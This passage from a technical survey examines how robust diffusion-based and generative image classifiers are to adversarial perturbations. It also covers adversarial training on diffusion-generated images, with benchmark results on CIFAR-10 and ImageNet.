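The 35.94% led Chen and colleagues to add a step before classification. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) first looks for a more probable image near the input:

$$\min_{\hat x}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t)-\epsilon\|_2^2\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat x - x\|_\infty \leq 8/255.$$

The label is unknown at this point, so the model predicts the noise without one. RDC takes five gradient steps, each with one random noise level and one draw of noise, and then runs the diffusion classifier on the result. The gradient steps have the same goal as PixelDefend but use a diffusion model instead of PixelCNN.

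All the results below come from the same 512 CIFAR-10 test images. StAdv, as before, shifts pixels instead of changing their values:

| Classifier | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| Adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
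| Adversarial training on $\ell_2$ | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |

Both adversarially trained networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. RDC scores nearly 5 points higher than the better of them at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower. Its lead is much larger against attacks that differ from those used in adversarial training. However, StAdv caused no additional errors in the diffusion classifier, which could mean that the attack was not working against it.

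### How reliable the 75.67% is

Exact gradients through RDC's optimisation require second derivatives of the denoising error, which take a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues therefore used BPDA, which treats the optimisation as if it returned its input unchanged, and let AutoAttack choose the steps. They ran several checks:

- With only one optimisation step, exact gradients fit in memory. Accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA.
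- An attack that also tried to keep the denoising error low, so that the optimisation would leave the image alone, gave 77.54%.
- Averaging gradients over 5 or 10 random draws was no more effective than using one, on a sample of 64 images.

The agreement in the first check is the best evidence that RDC is robust, since a single step nearly doubled the diffusion classifier's accuracy under an attack that used exact gradients. But BPDA may still be inaccurate over five steps, because its errors can accumulate, and it had overstated DiffPure's robust accuracy by 35 points. The one-step version also scored slightly below adversarial training, so RDC's lead depends entirely on the five-step version, which was not tested with exact gradients.

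The optimisation step itself is another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues also placed it in front of an ordinary Wide ResNet. Robust accuracy was 2.34% when each step averaged over all noise levels and 71.68% when each step used one random level, although the two versions move the image in the same direction on average. They attribute the difference to a smoothing effect of the randomness and argue that their attack had accounted for it. The same change mattered much less with the diffusion classifier. In a slower version of RDC, robust accuracy was 73.24% with averaging and 80.07% with one random level.

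*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that much of a diffusion purifier's measured robustness on CIFAR-10 depended on random draws. Fixing them during both attack and test cut its accuracy from 71.9% to 23.7%. The same test on RDC would measure how much its 75.67% accuracy depends on randomness.

The results on other datasets come from small samples. On 128 CIFAR-100 images, RDC had 53.12% robust accuracy, compared with 42.67% for adversarial training. On 256 images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 58.40% and 56.64%, a difference well within sampling error.

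The certified accuracy of smoothed diffusion classifiers gives some independent support, but it applies to a different system and provides no useful information about robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255.

### Cost and autoregressive classifiers

An adversarially trained network classifies a CIFAR-10 image in about 0.01 seconds on one graphics card. The diffusion classifier takes 9.76 seconds, because it runs the model for every class at every noise level. RDC takes 1.43 seconds per image with the network that handles all classes at once, or about four hours for the 10,000 test images. An attack takes hundreds of steps, each of which repeats this computation.

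Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that such classifiers need more computation as the number of classes grows, which limits full evaluation on ImageNet. RobustBench's rules would also exclude RDC because it uses random draws and an optimisation loop.

Chen, Inouye and Gao reduced the computation needed by using a visual autoregressive model. The model converts an image into 680 discrete tokens, arranged in scales from coarse to fine, and predicts each scale from the coarser ones. One pass through the network gives the likelihood for one class, with no averaging over noise levels. The five coarsest scales contain only 55 tokens, but these are enough to rule out most wrong classes with little computation. On 100 ImageNet classes, their classifier came within 1 percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with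 89 times less computation.

The likelihood of this model is sensitive to tiny changes. When Chen, Inouye and Gao added a little noise to an image's internal features, 69% of the tokens changed, although the reconstructed picture looked almost the same. Averaging the likelihood over a few noisy copies improved accuracy on clean images. However, an attacker could search for the changes that alter the likelihood most, and such changes may exist even when results under random noise are good.

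### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Recent work on generative classifiers has largely turned to distribution shift, in which the test images differ from the training images for reasons unrelated to any attack. A classifier may learn that waterbirds appear over water, for example, and then fail on a waterbird photographed on land. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared diffusion and autoregressive classifiers with ordinary ones on five such benchmarks. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data or on the group with the worst results:

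| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best alternative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue from a new hospital) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The "best alternative" is the strongest of three methods designed to discourage shortcuts. The generative classifiers scored highest on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on CelebA. On unshifted CivilComments data, they scored 79.8%, well below the 90.6% from ordinary training.

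Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to the training signal. Once a shortcut labels most training examples correctly, an ordinary classifier's loss is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it other features. A generative model must still model the rest of the input. They tested this explanation on CivilComments with a single architecture. Adding a model of $p(x)$ to ordinary training left accuracy on the worst group at about 35%, while learning $p(x|y)$ raised it to 61.4%.

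The advantage may not extend to every generative classifier. Chen, Inouye and Gao did not find the same robustness to distribution shift in their visual autoregressive model.

None of these benchmarks involves an attacker. The photographs of waterbirds on land exist independently of the classifier, whereas an attacker creates an adversarial example by searching for the image that a particular classifier handles worst. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite earlier findings that adversarial robustness does not carry over to distribution shift.

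Their simplified model, a linear generative classifier on Gaussian data, suggests why the reverse inference also fails. The classifier gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, so it almost ignores the shortcut when the true feature is consistent and the shortcut is not. When they made the true feature more variable, ordinary logistic regression did better than the generative classifier. The same weighting rule gave the faint pixel in the earlier example 100 times the weight of the obvious one. A feature can be highly consistent across natural images and still be small enough for an attacker to reverse within 8/255.

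## Training on generated images and generative features

A generative classifier must run its image model every time it classifies an image. A defender can instead use the model only during training, as a source of extra images or features, and then discard it. Classifiers trained this way have reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with about 57% for adversarial training on the original images alone. These figures are more trustworthy than those for purifiers because the classifier under attack is an ordinary differentiable network, with no cleaning step or random sampling.

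### Why adversarial training needs more data

Suppose an image has 3,072 values, each averaging 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A linear classifier sets its weights to the average of $yx$ over $n$ training images, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each weight is then 0.05 plus an estimation error of about $0.25/\sqrt{n}$. On a new image these errors largely cancel. An attacker who shifts every value against the sign of its weight makes them add up instead. At a budget of 8/255, the expected accuracies are:

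| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 98% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | about 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that the data needed for robustness grows polynomially with the number of input values, while one image is nearly enough for ordinary accuracy.

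A large network trained on too little data can memorise its attacked training images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a Wide ResNet (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, the equivalent of 400 passes through the training set. The network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at 54.57% after 86 epochs and then fell to 44.89%, while its clean accuracy fell by only 2 points. In a similar run, robust accuracy ended nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images. Rice and colleagues described this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020. The usual remedy is to stop training early.

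Training on more photographs also improves robustness. Researchers used to take them from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, and adding these photographs raised one network's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. The collection's owners have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.

### The training procedure

Gowal and colleagues replaced the extra photographs with generated ones. Rob-GAN had also trained a classifier on generated images, but its generator learned alongside the classifier. Here the generator is finished before adversarial training starts:

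1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the original training set, which for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images.
2. Sample a much larger set of images from the generative model, and have the ordinary classifier label them.
3. If there are plenty of samples, discard those that the classifier labels with low confidence.
4. Adversarially train a new classifier on batches that mix real and generated images.

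With $f$ for the new classifier, $f_0$ for the ordinary one and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss, the last step minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,f_0(x)\big)\Big].$$

The mixing factor $\alpha$ is the share of real images. The ordinary classifier $f_0$ can be highly vulnerable to attack, because it only labels unattacked images. It also doesn't have to be very accurate. When Gowal and colleagues used an $f_0$ with 74.47% accuracy instead of 95.68%, the new classifier's robust accuracy was 58.15%, still well above what it reached without generated images.

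Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model that accepts a class label, so they knew what each image was supposed to show. For their smaller experiments, they generated 5 million images and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently. When they wanted more than a million images, they kept every image they generated.

A generator can help an adversarially trained classifier even when both are trained on the same 50,000 photographs. The generator has no further information about the world, but its architecture and training lead it to combine and vary those images in plausible ways, which the classifier doesn't do well on its own.

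### GAN, VAE and diffusion samples

Gowal and colleagues generated a million images with each of four models, and another million from a normal distribution fitted to the pixels of each class. They trained a WRN-28-10 with each set, at the mixing proportion that suited it best. They also looked up each generated image's nearest neighbour among equal numbers of training, test and generated images, using a neural network's features to measure distance. Ideally, a third of the neighbours would come from each set:

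| Source of extra images | FID | Neighbour is another generated image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (a VAE) | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 (a GAN) | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

The samples from the normal distribution are coloured blurs, but they still added 0.93 points. This gain is small, since repeated training runs without extra images varied by about 0.4 points, but it appeared at every proportion of real images between 50% and 90%. To explain the gain, Gowal and colleagues argue that a network of unlimited capacity can learn from the realistic samples without being harmed by the rest, provided the labels are right and every realistic image has some chance of being generated. A real network has limited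 capacity, so blurs become harmful when they make up most of each batch.

The differences between the generators are clearest when the classifier is trained without real images. Training on DDPM images alone gave 58.43% robust accuracy, more than training on the original photographs, while BigGAN images alone gave 43.34%. The classifier trained on BigGAN images did 51.61 points better on new BigGAN images than on real test images, so it had learned to be robust, but on images that were too similar to one another.

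With 100 million DDPM images and a larger network (WRN-70-16), Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10%, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier result without external photographs. To check for obfuscated gradients, they also ran the black-box Square Attack, which found no adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks had missed.

### Measuring how close generated images are to real ones

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but training on its images gave a less robust classifier. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, also found that FID did not predict which generator would help most, and they derived an alternative metric from a bound on how robustness transfers.

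A classifier's average robustness is the average distance from an image to the nearest input it gets wrong. Suppose each real image $x$ is paired with a generated image $x'$ of the same class. If the nearest error to $x'$ is at distance $r$, the triangle inequality puts the nearest error to $x$ at least $r - d(x,x')$ away. Averaging over the pairing with the smallest average distance shows that average robustness on real and generated images can differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, computed class by class. If average robustness is 1.0 on generated images and the Wasserstein distance is 0.3, average robustness is at least 0.7 on real images. If the Wasserstein distance is 2, the lower bound is negative and gives no useful guarantee.

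That distance is hard to estimate from samples. An ordinary discriminator is no substitute, because even a four-layer network could separate generated from real images almost perfectly for every generator they tried. Sehwag and colleagues therefore let an attacker perturb both kinds of image by up to $\epsilon$ and measured how quickly the best discriminator's accuracy $A(\epsilon)$ falls towards the 50% expected from guessing:

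$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \Big(A(\epsilon) - \tfrac12\Big)\,d\epsilon.$$

Suppose every real image sits at one point and every generated image at another, a distance $t$ away. The discriminator classifies every image correctly until $\epsilon = t/2$, when the attacker can move both kinds of image to the midpoint. Beyond that, its accuracy is no better than chance. ARC is then $\tfrac12 \times t/2 = t/4$, a quarter of the Wasserstein distance. In general, four times ARC is a lower bound on that distance, so a low ARC does not prove that a generator is close to the real data.

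In their experiments, ARC correctly ranked the generators by how much they helped, with diffusion models ahead of GANs. The same kind of discriminator can score individual images, and choosing the images closest to the real data worked better than choosing at random. Their generated images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7.5 points for $\ell_\infty$ and 6.7 for $\ell_2$. Adding the images to the training data for randomised smoothing raised certified accuracy by 7.6 points.

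### The 2023 results

Wang and colleagues kept the training procedure almost unchanged but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model with a lower FID. At a perturbation size of 8/255, their WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, which were 4.58 and 8.03 points above the previous best results without external data. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 93.25%, eliminating most of the drop that adversarial training usually causes.

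The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairly well controlled, because the earlier record came from the same architecture trained for the same number of epochs on twice as many generated images. On CIFAR-100, the new classifier also had 50 times as many generated images as the old one. When trained on one million generated images for half as many epochs as the old record, it scored 38.69%, so about half of the 8-point gain came from using better images. Better labels may have helped too, because a class-conditional generator doesn't need a classifier to label its images, and an ordinary classifier labels only about 80% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly.

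The gains on TinyImageNet come partly from the extra real photographs used to train the generator. Robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 23.40% with EDM trained only on TinyImageNet, and reached 31.30% with a version trained on all of ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues had also used a model trained on ImageNet for their TinyImageNet result.

### Diversity, image quality and longer training

Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images while keeping the number of training steps fixed, which separates the effect of new images from that of longer training:

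| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million images added 9 points and eliminated robust overfitting, while the next 49 million added about 1 point. Most of the gain at this training length therefore comes from giving the classifier too many different images to memorise.

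Longer training explains much of the rest, but only when combined with generated images. Without them, increasing training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, increasing it from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the best robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%.

Improving image quality raises robust accuracy most when the images are poor. EDM makes poor images with 5 denoising steps (FID 35.54), and training on a million of them gave a robust accuracy of 57.78%. Using 10 steps gave 62.81% (FID 2.48), and 20 steps gave 63.35% (FID 1.82). Five training runs at 20 steps varied by about 0.12 points, so the improvement from 10 steps to 20 is probably real, though small. FID doesn't fully explain differences in robustness, even within one family of models. EDM without class labels had a better FID at 20 steps (1.96) than the labelled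 version at 10, but gave a less robust classifier (62.45%).

To be useful, extra training images have to be new as well as realistic. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, gives a better FID than BigGAN, but about 90% of the blends have a training image as their nearest neighbour, and mixup had failed to improve robust accuracy in earlier work. Huang and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that quality may not even be the main factor, partly because other researchers had found diffusion-generated images easier to classify than real ones.

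### Scaling up and its limits

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. After simplification, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{v}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{u},$$

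where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The last term doesn't shrink as the network or the dataset grows, so the images' quality sets a floor on the loss. All of their generators were diffusion models or close relatives, for which FID is probably a better guide than it is across different kinds of model.

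Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of images. Under this rule, a defender with ten times as much computation should use a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images if the images are poor, or a network about 3.6 times as large and about 2.7 times as many images if they are good. Earlier record-holders had departed from these proportions. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the 2023 result with 20% less training computation. With more computation and 300 million generated images, they reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

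The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect images. Reaching 90% would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards, compared with slightly over $10^{21}$ operations for the 74% network. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but it makes simple scaling look infeasible.

Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would also score only about 90% on CIFAR-10 images attacked by AutoAttack, because about a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label. For example, one altered picture of a horse stopped looking like a horse. Attacks are more likely to make the original label wrong when the network is robust, because they have to add visible features of another class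 to fool it.

The budget of 8/255 was supposed to be small enough to preserve the label, but for these tiny photographs it sometimes isn't. Images that lose their label aren't adversarial examples under the usual definition, and counting them as errors understates the classifier's robustness. If the invalid tenth all fall among the 26% of images that the network got wrong, it was right on 74 of the remaining 90, or 82%.

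### Aligning a classifier with diffusion features

Generated images use only the output of a diffusion model. Huang and colleagues also use the features that it computes internally while removing noise. During adversarial training, their method does the following for each image:

1. Add a little noise to the clean image, run a frozen diffusion model on it, and record the features from the middle of the network.
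2. Attack the classifier with PGD as usual, and record the classifier's own features for the attacked image.
3. Use a small extra network to convert the classifier's features into the same format as the diffusion features.
4. Update the classifier to lower its usual loss and bring the two sets of features closer together.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta)),\; h_{\text{diff}}(x_t)\big),$$

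where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, $h$ stands for features, $g$ is the extra network, $x_t$ is the noisy clean image and $\lambda = 1.2$. The cosine is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction. The attacked image therefore has to lead the classifier to features like those the diffusion model finds in the clean one. After training, the defender discards both $g$ and the diffusion model.

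| Dataset and network | Generated images | AutoAttack without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |

The perturbation budget on ImageNet is 4/255, and the ImageNet networks start from weights trained on a large outside collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the gain is much smaller when training already uses generated images, so the two methods probably supply some of the same information. Training takes only about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet.

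Two controls suggest that the benefit comes from the diffusion model's training. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, and used its features as the alignment target. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, lower than the 63.35% reached without alignment. When they used features from the image models DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, adversarial training on ImageNet collapsed within a few epochs.

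### Light classifiers on frozen diffusion features

A cheaper idea is to skip adversarial training and train a small classifier on the diffusion features themselves. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, add noise to the input, run a frozen diffusion model and pass its features to either a linear layer or a single attention layer. They report these results on CIFAR-10:

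| Final layer (noise step) | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (10) | 81% | 61% | 60% | 4% |
| Attention (50) | 81% | 34% | 33% | 46% |
| Attention (90) | 73% | 39% | 44% | 56% |

The attention rows can't be accurate measures of robustness. AutoAttack includes a version of APGD, so its figure should not be 12 or 13 points higher than APGD's. The likely cause is the random noise that the classifier adds to each input, which AutoAttack's default suite handles badly. When Huang and colleagues averaged gradients over random draws of the noise, the second row's figure fell from 46% to 17.3%. They don't give a corrected figure for the 56%, so it is best ignored.

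An ordinary vision transformer had 0% accuracy under the same AutoAttack test, so frozen diffusion features probably provide some robustness. Huang and colleagues also tested a linear layer on diffusion features with the noise fixed. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but needed adversarial training to be competitive at the usual perturbation budget. Yagoda and colleagues present the method as a low-compute alternative and accept that adversarially trained networks are more robust.

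### The leading figures

By early 2024, the highest CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at 8/255 was the 71.07% that Peng and colleagues had obtained by modifying the architecture used by Wang and colleagues. Later papers report further gains:

| Work | Year | Generated images | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 2021 | 100 million | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 50 million | 70.69% |
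| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 300 million | 74% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | 50 million | 72.03% |

Huang and colleagues compare their 72.03% with other leading methods in a table that omits the higher 74% result. They used a sixth as many generated images, so their method may be more efficient.

The alignment experiments reached 56.42% on ImageNet, compared with the 45.30% that Gowal and colleagues reported at the same budget, but most of that difference comes from newer networks with outside pretraining. Gowal and colleagues gained less than 1 point from generated images in their longer training run and almost nothing with a smaller network, while Huang and colleagues gained 3 to 5 points.

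### Costs and other threat models

At the speeds Wang and colleagues report, generating 50 million small images takes about 440 hours on one A100 graphics card, and training the WRN-70-16 on them takes about 2,650. The defender does this only once, and classifying an image afterwards takes no more computation than with any other network of the same size.

Training against one threat model still gives limited protection against others. Huang and colleagues took networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255 and tested them on $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 0.5. Generated images at first raised $\ell_2$ accuracy from 62.28% to 70.25%. The two networks that set records in 2023, with 70.69% and 71.07% at 8/255, did no better under $\ell_2$, scoring 69.78% and 68.71% respectively. Later vision transformers with 71.31% and 72.03% at 8/255 improved the $\ell_2$ scores to 72.00%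 and 73.68%. All of these are well below the 84.86% that Wang and colleagues reached by training for $\ell_2$. On ImageNet, generated images raised a vision transformer's $\ell_\infty$ accuracy from 51.62% to 54.88% but lowered its accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0 from 53.26% to 50.75%. Aligning its features with the diffusion model raised the $\ell_2$ figure to 55.81%.

Attacks that move pixels or redraw the image lower accuracy more, as the earlier StAdv and ScoreAG results showed for networks trained with generated images. A generator can supply more varied training images, but the attack used in training still determines which perturbations the classifier learns to resist.
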